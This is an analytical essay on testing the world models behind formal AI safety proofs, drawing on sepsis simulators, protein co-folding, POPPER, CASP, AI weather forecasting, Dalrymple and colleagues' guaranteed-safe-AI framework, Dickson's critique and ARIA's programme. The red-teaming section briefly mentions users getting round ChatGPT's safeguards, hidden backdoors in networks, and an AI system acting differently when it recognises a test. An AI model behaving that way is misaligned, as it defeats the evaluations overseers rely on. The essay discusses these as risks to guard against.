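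The researchers tried the method on Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, using the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The actions were doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure during the first four hours. They used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 quantities, and the rest to test them. They corrected for the number of hypotheses so that the chance of any false rejection was at most 5%.

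Pulse failed on most of the 14 quantities. The tests rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses about chloride in the blood and 21 of 94 about sodium, compared with 1 of 46 and 9 of 46 when Cornish and colleagues used Manski's original limits. The errors also had a consistent direction, which gives Pulse's developers a starting point for correcting the model. For example, Pulse predicted too little chloride and too much sodium.

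Comparing the simulator directly with the records could have been misleading. In one example, the predicted blood bicarbonate levels were close to the recorded ones, yet the limits refuted the prediction for the first hour. In another, the predicted and recorded levels were further apart, but the limits refuted none of the predictions.

A more serious restriction for a safety claim is that the tests concerned averages, taken after Cornish and colleagues had limited the extreme values. They replaced any value in the lowest or highest fifth of the range seen in patients with the value at the inner edge of that fifth, so predictions of a mildly high sodium level and a lethal one could count as the same. An evaluator who cares about rare deaths would need to test how often the outcome crosses a dangerous level. The method allows this because the frequency of a yes-or-no outcome is also an average.

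### Proteins that should no longer bind

Sometimes theory predicts an experiment's result so firmly that a tester can check a model against the theory before running the experiment. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, did this with programs that predict how a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, fit together. One of them, AlphaFold 3, placed about 81% of the ligands in a standard test within two ten-billionths of a metre of their measured positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. Masters and colleagues wanted to know whether the programs had learned the forces that hold a ligand in place, or mainly the patterns in known proteins.

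Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. In the input to four programs, they replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket where ATP binds. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

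With glycine, all four programs still put ATP in its usual place. With phenylalanine, two of them left it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms. In the predictions for the third alteration, ATP also stayed in the original site. The programs' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, a protein that none of the programs had been trained on. Three of the four programs placed its ligand correctly in the unaltered protein, and those three kept it in nearly the same place after every alteration.

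AlphaFold 3 then made predictions for a set of 285 pairs of proteins and ligands. More than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position after each kind of alteration, even when the confidence score was high. This is likely because the programs rely heavily on known similar proteins, and changing a few amino acids probably doesn't change which ones they find.

These comparisons are with physical expectation, because nobody made the altered proteins and measured whether they bind. Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with detailed simulations of how the atoms move, and estimated how much of the time each ligand would stay bound. The estimate was 61% for unaltered CDK2 and zero for the second and third alterations. With glycine it was still 42%, because ATP kept some of its contacts with the protein's backbone, so the programs' predictions for the glycine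 version may not be wrong.

The simulations raise a similar doubt about Chai-1, a program that seemed to do well. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one by one to glucose, which should gradually stop it from binding to its protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. But in their simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, compared with 91% for unmodified glucose, and the share fell to 6% only after the second. Experts' expectations can thus be wrong in either direction, and the simulation that corrects them is also a model. The evidence is strongest when a prediction has overlapping atoms, because that contradicts undisputed physics.

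A separate benchmark, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, also found that accuracy depended strongly on how similar a case was to the training data. The programs can still help find new ligands. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, earlier checks had suggested that AlphaFold 2's structures were worse than measured ones for predicting where ligands bind, yet researchers who used both to look for new ligands had about equal success with each. But a program that is good enough to suggest candidates for laboratory testing may not be good enough to prove that a new molecule will not bind to something in the body.

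Tests like these cost little, so they are useful for deciding which altered proteins to make. A laboratory that can afford to make five could choose ones that a program predicts will bind firmly and the atomic simulation predicts will not bind at all. This is another experiment on which two models disagree, and these two are less likely to share an error because they have very different origins.

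### Tests designed by AI agents

AI agents can also propose the tests. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which one agent derives a measurable consequence of a hypothesis and designs a test of it, and a second agent writes and runs the analysis. In the published trials the agents used existing datasets, though the design also allows for laboratory experiments.

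An agent that keeps testing until it finds something will eventually be misled by chance. POPPER controls this risk with *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value can reach 20 in at most one case in 20, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1.

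One can think of an e-value as the result of a bet against the hypothesis. Suppose the robot's model gives each stop at most a 1% chance of running long, and the tester suspects the chance is really 5%. She starts with 1 and multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, after every long stop, and by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, after every other stop. If the model is right, she can't expect to gain, because the average multiplier is at most 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99), which equals 1. Three long stops in the first 40 would bring her total to about 27, and she could reject the model at the 5% level because 27 is more than 1/0.05, or 20.

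She can also check the total after every stop and end the experiment whenever she likes. If the model is right, the probability that the total will ever reach 20 is at most 5%. The usual p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true, has no such guarantee when it is checked repeatedly. E-values therefore suit expensive experiments, which the tester wants to end as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

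POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the results. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5, so an uninformative test halves the total. The multiplication is valid only if nobody chooses a test after seeing the data it will use, so POPPER's design agent sees only the names and descriptions of the columns in unused datasets. In a physical experiment, the data don't exist until someone has designed the test, but a tester can still break the rule by choosing the analysis after seeing the data.

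To assess the claim that a gene regulates a certain immune signal, POPPER tries to reject the *null hypothesis* that it does not, so a rejection supports the claim. Someone testing a verification model would instead take "the model is right" as the null hypothesis, so a rejection would count against the model. In both cases, the agent must test something that the null hypothesis implies. For example, finding that the robot's battery drains faster than expected is not evidence against a model that makes no prediction about batteries. POPPER uses another AI check to discard such irrelevant tests.

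Huang and colleagues tested the system on 86 hypotheses from published research in several fields and on two sets of hypotheses about genes and immune signals. They set the target for false rejections at 10%. The table shows the rates they measured, including for a version without the relevance check and one that combined p-values using Fisher's method.

| False rejections | Published research | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
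|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Without relevance check | 13% | 34% | 30% |
| Fisher's method | 31% | 26% | 17% |

POPPER detected between 58% and 64% of the real relationships. Nine computational biologists did about as well on the interleukin-2 hypotheses, though the group was too small to reveal modest differences. POPPER was nearly ten times as fast. If a similar system detected 60% of flawed verification models and raised false alarms on 10% of sound ones, finding nothing would lower an initial 30% probability of a flaw to about 16%.

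The mathematics guarantees the error rate only if the tests are valid. When Huang and colleagues ran POPPER with a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, false rejections on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose to 78%, even though the e-value formula was the same. In an analysis of the system's failures, the most common causes were misread p-values (36%) and ineffective test designs (28%). These results come from language models released in 2024, and stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes.

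The trials' method of measuring false rejections misses some errors, and stronger models won't necessarily fix that. Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of real datasets, which destroys every relationship between them. In real data, a gene can be correlated with an immune signal without regulating it, perhaps because both respond to an infection. An agent that treats such a correlation as evidence of regulation would make an error that tests on shuffled data can't detect. The drivers' records posed the same problem. An agent with a laboratory could avoid it here by switching the gene off and measuring the signal.

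### Experiments that nobody should run

Searching for experiments where models disagree can lead to the most dangerous experiment available. Suppose two models of a lake both fit the past records and predict that people can safely catch 20% of the fish each year. At 40%, one model predicts a slow decline and the other predicts a collapse from which the fish never recover. Catching 40% for a few years would show which prediction is right, but if it is the collapse, the test would destroy the fishery.

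Old records don't help if nobody has ever caught that much, because π in Manski's formula is then zero and the limits cover every possible outcome.

A harmless substitute sometimes works. The car in the track tests hit a dummy, and since the car, its software and the road were real, the collision was good evidence about what would happen to a person. For larger hazards, such as a breach at a nuclear reactor, the substitute usually has to differ from the real thing in more ways, so a correct prediction supports the model less.

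Engineers can also test the steps that lead to a disaster without letting the disaster happen. At a chemical plant where an explosion would require two failures, they might measure how often a relief valve sticks and how often an alarm fails. But a fire could both jam the valve and burn through the alarm cable, and testing each part separately would not reveal that.

The fishery manager could also approach the danger slowly, raising the catch from 20% to 22%, then to 24%, and stopping if the stock falls faster than the optimistic model predicts. This is safe only if the warning comes before the collapse is inevitable, and the two models may make different predictions about whether it will.

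If no acceptable experiment can distinguish between the models, the verifier can keep both and require the safety claim to hold under each. An AI system that manages the lake would then have to limit its catch to 20%, even if the fish population could withstand 40%. This caution may be worthwhile, but it protects the lake only from dangers that at least one of the models includes.

The builders could also put untested conditions outside the declared envelope and forbid the system to enter them. They again need a model to prove that it never will. Suppose the system has a fixed quota in tonnes that equals 20% of the stock, and a warm summer kills half the fish. The same quota is now 40% of what remains, so the system has entered the forbidden range without changing what it does. A proof that rules this out depends on how accurately the model represents warm summers.

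## Blind predictions and track records

The robot's owner can also collect evidence without choosing any experiments. Each morning she could store the model's predictions of the day's stops where nobody can alter them, then score them in the evening. After a year she would have a track record for the model.

### What fixing the prediction first rules out

A held-out test is worthless if the answers have leaked into the model, and leaks are hard to exclude when developers train models on much of what people have published. In one recent benchmark, general-purpose language models attempted the same task as entrants in early protein-structure prediction contests and beat the best automated methods of that time. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models are remembering their training data. Testing models on structures that nobody has measured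 yet avoids this problem.

Recording the prediction before the result is known also stops the builders from adjusting the model to fit the result. If the predictions are public, nobody can quietly drop the bad ones, as the Duke developers did with more than half of their samples. A public record is useful only if someone other than the forecaster chooses the questions and unanswered questions count against the score. Otherwise the forecaster could build a good record by predicting only easy cases, such as stops on dry concrete.

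A blind prediction can still be easy, because a new protein may closely resemble a hundred known ones, and tomorrow's stops may be much like today's.

### The Brier score

The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

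Suppose the robot makes 100 stops, 20 of them on damp floors. Sixteen of the stops on damp floors run long, and so do four of the 80 on dry floors. Three people forecast the chance of a long stop each time:

| Forecaster | Forecast on damp floor | Forecast on dry floor | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 80% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Carl | 100% | 50% | 0.24 |

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as they forecast. Ann is perfectly calibrated, since 20 of the 100 stops run long, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide where to slow down. Carl separates risky stops from safe ones as well as Ben does, but his probabilities are wrong. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate risky stops from safe ones. A forecaster who knows only the overall frequency scores 0.16. Telling damp floors from dry ones lowers this by 0.09 for both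 Ben and Carl, and Carl's poor calibration adds 0.17.

Carl's problem is easier to fix than Ann's. Once he has a track record, somebody can use it to replace his 100% with 80% and his 50% with 5%. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) applies this kind of correction to AlphaFold's scores for the places where proteins touch, turning them into calibrated probabilities that the predicted contact is good enough. This kind of correction can't help Ann, because she says the same thing every time.

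The Brier score is poor at detecting the errors that matter most to a safety proof. If one stop in 1,000 is longer than expected, a model that always gives a long stop a 0.1% chance scores 0.000999, and one that always gives it a 0% chance scores 0.001. The scores barely differ, but the second model is unsound because it rules out something that happens. Evaluators therefore need a separate count of observed outcomes that the model ruled out, and for a set-valued model that count is the main result.

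### CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. Every two years since 1994, CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested how well researchers can predict that shape from the amino acid sequence. Laboratories that are about to determine a structure give the sequence to the organisers, who release it to the competitors as a target. Independent assessors later compare the predictions with the measured structure. Assessors may not compete in the parts they judge (CASP, 2026). *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scoring also penalises groups for targets they skip.

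The 2024 round, CASP16, drew over 128,000 submissions from 110 research groups on 101 targets (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). For single proteins, the best predictions are now about as accurate as the test can measure. On a scale from 0 to 100 for agreement with the measured backbone, the median best score passed 90 in 2020, when AlphaFold2 first competed, and has risen only slightly since. Yuan and colleagues found no target in 2024 for which the best predictions got the overall fold wrong. For three targets, an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to the experimental structures.

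Other kinds of target remain hard. The table gives results from Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

| Target | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Antibodies and similar molecules bound to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight |
| RNA with no known related structure | Almost all predictions poor, and deep learning no better than older methods |
| Position of a small molecule on a protein | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions accurate enough for a chemist choosing what to make next |
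| Strength with which a small molecule binds | Weak agreement with measurements, even when groups received the measured structures |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | Five partial successes in ten, but only one accurate structure of a previously unknown shape |

The small-molecule set was fairly easy because the proteins involved were well-known drug targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the multi-protein complexes as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly.

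Most of the hard targets lack close relatives in the training data. Far fewer RNA structures are known than protein structures, and an antibody and the molecule it binds lack the long shared evolutionary history that would give clues about where they touch. So even without leaks, a model's track record depends on how closely the new cases resemble its training data.

One failure is especially relevant to models of a system that acts, because it involved an intervention, and interventions are rare in a database of mostly natural proteins. Experimenters had cut a viral protein short, which probably made part of the chain fold back and join the rest. Most groups predicted that this part would stick out as a helix, as it may in the uncut protein. Yuan and colleagues think the programs failed because they are insensitive to such cuts. Similarly, the programs in the protein-ligand study kept ATP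 in a pocket that should no longer hold it.

CASP also tests whether anyone can tell which predictions are good. For each of 24 single proteins, the assessors had about 8,000 candidate structures. The structure with the highest AlphaFold2 confidence typically scored only about 0.02 below the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Wall task, by contrast, the predicted cost did not help identify bad plans. But the planner had selected for low predicted cost over many rounds, while the protein candidates came from mass sampling.

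The organisers announced the results of the 2026 round at the end of November. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes (毛 and 杨, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). Their system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among the results. The supercomputing centre itself supplied this information, and a first place shows only that the team beat its rivals. All of them may still have been far from the measured structures on the hardest targets.

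For that round, CASP's organisers looked for targets of kinds that deep learning had failed on before. This makes the contest partly an adversarial search, which is a sensible way to drive progress, but the average score no longer estimates how often the programs are wrong about an ordinary protein. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare. The assessors suspect that some of the apparent improvement on protein complexes between 2022 and 2024 came from slightly easier targets.

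### Weather forecasts

Weather centres find out much sooner whether their forecasts were right. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based system, IFS, and an AI system, AIFS, which was trained on past weather data and makes forecasts four times a day. In February 2025, ECMWF put into operation the version of AIFS that makes a single forecast, and in the middle of that year it added a version that makes many slightly different forecasts (ECMWF, 2026).

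According to ECMWF's evaluators, both versions predict large-scale weather patterns very skilfully and improve on some of IFS's systematic errors. They also capture extreme weather, but get the magnitude of some types wrong. In 2026 the centre introduced a second version of AIFS alongside an upgrade to IFS. ECMWF's *Newsletter no 187* (2026) says the aim is to combine the two approaches, not to replace the physics.

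ECMWF scores each quantity separately, so a good average can't hide a weak result. Its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that errors in temperature and wind near the ground fell by 10% in the ensemble forecast, while skill in predicting rain and snow improved by at most 1%. Errors in night-time temperature forecasts also differed strongly between summer and winter (ECMWF, 2026), so a record from June to August would have been a poor guide to January.

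A model that predicts well on average can still have a dangerous weakness. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024. The AI model Pangu-Weather predicted their tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. People in the path of such a storm would get less warning from Pangu-Weather than from the physics-based models.

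### Storms removed from the training data

A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans artificially by removing strong storms from the training data of an AI weather model, FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-step scale. For a third version they removed those storms only from the North Atlantic, and for a fourth only from the western Pacific. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

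All the versions were about equally accurate for global weather. But the one trained without any storms above Category 2 failed to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, and predicted that Category 5 storms would be much weaker than they were. The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they transferred what they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

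*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern for the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. The rainfall was about twice the highest in the region's training data, yet the AI model GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. The researchers attribute the model's success to comparable storms in other regions and found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones.

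FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones forecast cyclones better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two it classes as operational beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. These results are consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings, because the newer models' training data still included strong storms. They suggest that AI models can forecast severe storms well when they have learned from similar ones.

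For someone evaluating a verification model, the equal scores on global weather are the most important result. A record of ordinary forecasts could not have distinguished the version trained on strong storms from the one trained without them. The method also tests how well a model predicts unprecedented events without anyone having to wait for one or cause one. The warehouse model's builders could delete every wet-floor stop from their data, rebuild the model from the rest, and see whether it still predicts those stops. That would test their way of building models more than the finished model, and they could delete only the kinds of event they already know about.

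### From a good record to adequacy

Like a set of held-out tests, a long record can miss rare situations and count common ones many times. If the loading bay floods once in 50 years on average, a ten-year record will probably contain no flood. A single week-long storm, however, adds 28 forecasts to the record if the centre makes four a day.

A model's track record also covers only what happened when people behaved as they usually do. This matters little for weather forecasting, since forecasters rarely try to change the weather. But a verification model has to predict the results of an AI system's actions, including some that nobody has tried. A model could forecast a city's traffic correctly every day for ten years and still be wrong about what happens when an AI system closes a bridge.

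A track record may stop applying once the verified system is acting, because the system can change its surroundings, whereas a hurricane forecast doesn't change the hurricane's path. A warehouse robot, for example, wears the floor smooth along the routes it uses most, so after a year of correct predictions the friction there may have fallen below 0.4. People can also respond to predictions. If the model predicts that the robot will hit a shelf and someone moves the shelf, a careless scorer will mark the prediction wrong. The prediction should have been about what would happen if nobody moved the shelf, and the record can't show whether that was right.

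### Errors that nobody was looking for

Despite these limits, a long record can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for. AIFS performed very well when it first went into operation. Then its forecasts began to show what ECMWF nicknamed "Rain Pox", blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF had upgraded its physics-based system, which changed the soil moisture values that AIFS received as input. AIFS had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain. Rain wets the soil, so the two go together in the training data, and the mistake did no obvious harm until the soil values changed.

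The centre corrected the inputs and retrained AIFS with less weight on soil moisture, which also improved its scores slightly. A tester could have found the fault earlier by changing only the soil moisture, but she would have needed a reason to pick that from many possible changes. Daily use exposed the fault without anyone suspecting soil moisture. The evaluators later found false snowfall too, and they still look for what they call "strange behaviours".

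Waiting for a track record to reveal errors is acceptable when the error is a wrong forecast of rain, which does little harm, but not when the first error kills somebody. Track records are therefore most useful for finding frequent, mild errors, and searches are most useful for finding rare or dangerous ones.

A rough calculation shows that a clean track record and a failed search for flaws can be much more reassuring together than either is alone. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has a consequential flaw. Suppose also that two thirds of the plausible flaws would show up in ordinary use, and that a year's record would reveal 95% of those but none of the others. A clean record then lowers the 30% to about 14%. A search that covers only unusual conditions, and would find 90% of the flaws there, lowers it to 23% if it finds nothing. If both find nothing, the probability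 falls to about 3%. Searchers therefore do best to concentrate on conditions that the record doesn't cover.

The record can also supply starting points for a search. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to Fiona's starting conditions that would have sent it towards the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's, making it more intense. They found similar cases for four other hurricanes. A separate physics-based model could show whether these storms are plausible, but nobody can check them against a real storm because they exist only in the model's predictions.

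Errors found during use help measure how good an earlier search was. Suppose five consequential errors are found in the robot's model in its first year of use, and the searchers had reported three of them beforehand. This suggests a detection power of about 60%, based on real errors rather than planted ones. With only five errors, the 95% interval runs from 15% to 95%, and the estimate covers only the kinds of error that turn up within a year.

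Searchers can also build a track record. Before each test, the builders and the searchers could each write down the probability that the model will fail, and somebody else could keep their Brier scores. If the builders repeatedly put the chance of failure at 2% and the model failed 20% of the tests, the owner would have a reason to discount the builders' confidence about conditions that nobody can test.

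## What passing would justify in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the warehouse robot's developer has a valid proof, and a team has spent a month looking for a consequential mismatch between the verification model and reality without finding one. The developer wants to include that result in the safety case, and a regulator has to decide how strongly it supports the claim that the robot is safe enough.

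### Red-teaming the AI and red-teaming its model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* seems to give the regulator a reason to ignore the result. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that red-teaming an AI system (attacking it to find unsafe behaviour) provides no rigorous guarantee, because the testers could miss serious failures. Evaluators spent several months testing ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system could also contain a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger.

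Dalrymple and colleagues propose a proof that relies on a world model as an alternative to red-teaming. But searching for the model's mismatches with reality is also red-teaming, and it can miss things too. They rank methods of verifying an AI system from 0 to 10. Automated red-teaming, in which a tool picks new inputs based on earlier results, is at Level 4, or Level 5 if the tool can also see inside the system. They say that strong guarantees need at least Level 8, where the tester has a formula for how much of the system's state space remains uncovered. Nobody has such a formula for a warehouse floor. If a search is the main evidence for the model, the guarantee depends on a method that Dalrymple and colleagues consider too weak for strong guarantees.

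The best reply is that a model is easier to check than an AI system, partly because experts can read it as well as test it. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that an AI system might recognise a test and act differently during it, but a formula for stopping distance gives the same output for the same inputs whether or not it is being tested. Where the builders are unsure, they can widen the range of outcomes the model allows, so that the verifier takes their uncertainty into account. How far this reply succeeds depends on the kind of model.

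### The reply at each level of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues also sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table describes what a search for mismatches could add.

| Level | World model | What a search could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions about the world implicit in the training data | Nothing, because there are no explicit predictions to contradict |
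| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Where its predictions fail, but usually not why |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic cause-and-effect models | Whether it gives enough weight to what really happens |
| 3 | Probabilistic cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | What the experts overlooked |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physics | Whether the real situation is the one described |
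| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Nothing, because the proof assumes nothing about the world |

At Level 1 the reply mostly fails. Nobody can read a neural simulator like a formula, and it could contain a backdoor like any other neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many learning methods produce confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations, so the simulator's predictions may not reflect uncertainty where they should.

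At Level 2, experts can read any single model that the generator produces, but not all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing whether the generator gives enough credence to specific human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature. This check is useful, but it would not reveal anything the scientists had also left out, whereas a search for predictions that reality contradicts could.

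The reply is strongest at Level 3. An expert who reads the robot's model can see that it contains friction but no water. The remaining errors are then the ones careful reading misses, so evaluators should measure how often the searchers find such errors.

Searching is still necessary at Level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physics is completely accurate in certain domains, and they would also require the system to stay within those domains. But a developer who can use physics to predict how a tyre behaves on a wet floor still has to find out whether this floor is wet. The proof still needs facts about the building, and those can change, for example when someone mops the floor.

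A Level 5 proof can cover the robot's brake command but not its stopping distance, because the floor could be icy.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one system can use rigorous models for engineered parts and weaker ones for people and societies. If the safety claim depends on both, a regulator should examine most closely the weakest model the proof uses.

### Ninety per cent over a thousand steps

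By Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, a proof over n steps has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of carrying over to the real system, where ε is the model's error probability per step. If ε is at most 0.0001, a proof over 1,000 steps has at least about a 90% chance of carrying over.

If the model has at least a 0.9999 chance of being right at each step, given that it has been right at every earlier step, then its chance of being right at all thousand steps is at least 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5%. If the 0.0001 limit on error applies only to each step considered separately, the errors could all fall in different runs, and the guaranteed chance is 1 − nε, which here is 90%. The difference hardly matters over a thousand steps, but over ten thousand the first formula gives 37% and the second gives zero.

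The limit must also hold in the states the verified system visits. Suppose the robot's model is wrong only in the wet loading bay, where it is wrong at half the steps. If the bay accounts for 0.02% of steps in the tests but 1% in use, the error rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.005, and the bound over a thousand steps falls from 90% to less than 1%.

Evaluators can use the proof to decide where to look for wrong predictions. Until the model makes its first wrong prediction, the real system stays within the outcomes the model allows. That first error must therefore occur in a situation that is reachable in the model under the verified controller, and evaluators can ignore the rest. But they can't treat each reachable situation as a single case, because a description like "in the bay at 3 m/s" covers both a wet bay and a dry one.

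A clean search is evidence about whether a consequential mismatch exists, not how often the system would meet one, so it doesn't provide a value for ε. In the earlier example, a search with 90% detection power lowered the probability of a flaw from 30% to 4%. The proof therefore has a 96% chance of carrying over for any number of steps, as long as conditions stay within the declared envelope. Using 0.04 as ε would be a mistake, and would make the bound practically zero. The 96% figure sounds better than 90% over a thousand steps, but it depends on the prior and the measured detection power. To support an ε of 0.0001 directly, evaluators would need about 30,000 clean, independent tests from the right distribution. A safety case can include both results if it reports them separately.

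### The dispute over feasibility

All this assumes that somebody can build a model worth searching. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will build one soon for the most serious AI threats.

One of Dickson's examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to make sure the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed. An analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the code would leave about 80% of the risk.

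Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal" cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Modellers would also need data about the starting conditions, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the biological knowledge required for such proofs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

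Dickson expects AI to help more with proving theorems than with building models. He thinks major help with models will come only with superintelligence, if at all, which would be too late. He also points out that a proof may describe a different machine from the one in use, so somebody has to keep inspecting the hardware to rule that out.

A reader's comment on Dickson's post says he attacks a larger claim than his opponents make. That is fair for one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which doesn't require a simulated human body. But in the same paper they also imagine an AI agent that checks whether the risk of harmful applications from any given sequence stays below a set bound, so Dickson did not invent the larger claim.

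Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote one of the papers that Dickson criticises, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He says that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He also argues that known physics completely describes everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Another commenter disputes how tight that grounding is, saying that in practice scientists get from one level of description to the next with local approximations and a lot of measurement. Nobody, the commenter adds, could work out from quantum field theory alone how water freezes under pressure. If so, any of these approximations could make a verification model wrong, which is a reason to test the model.

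Another objection in the comments is that a programmer can prove her software behaves as she wants, but to prove that it never harms anything elsewhere, she would have to describe every way the rest of the world can break, including unknown bugs in strangers' database servers. In replies to other commenters, Omohundro describes a more limited goal. He wants to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, and to let an untrusted AI system submit designs with proofs that a trusted checker can verify. This avoids much of the difficulty but leaves out much of what an AI system might do.

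Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They include uncertainty in the model, and they argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. I don't think this conclusion follows as easily as they suggest.

A safety proof needs a model that is accurate for everything an AI system might bring about, whereas the system itself could succeed with a model that is accurate only along its chosen path.

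Part of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dickson accepts that formal models can yield estimates of failure rates, but finds an estimate of even a 1% chance of a dangerous pathogen much less interesting than a proof that it can't happen. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows an upper limit on the probability of harm. When the evidence for the model is a search that found no contradicted predictions, Dickson is right that the developer has an estimate, even if the safety case calls it a guarantee. Estimates can still be valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

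### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to produce such guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59m. davidad launched it and is now its technical advisor, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director.

ARIA's original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the change. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18m from training specialised AI models to building verification tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more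 resilient.

ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to completion. It is now spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, and the programme ends in late 2027. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) describes a funding call for "blue teams" that build verified defences and a red team that attacks using AI tools and has a budget of £2m to £3m.

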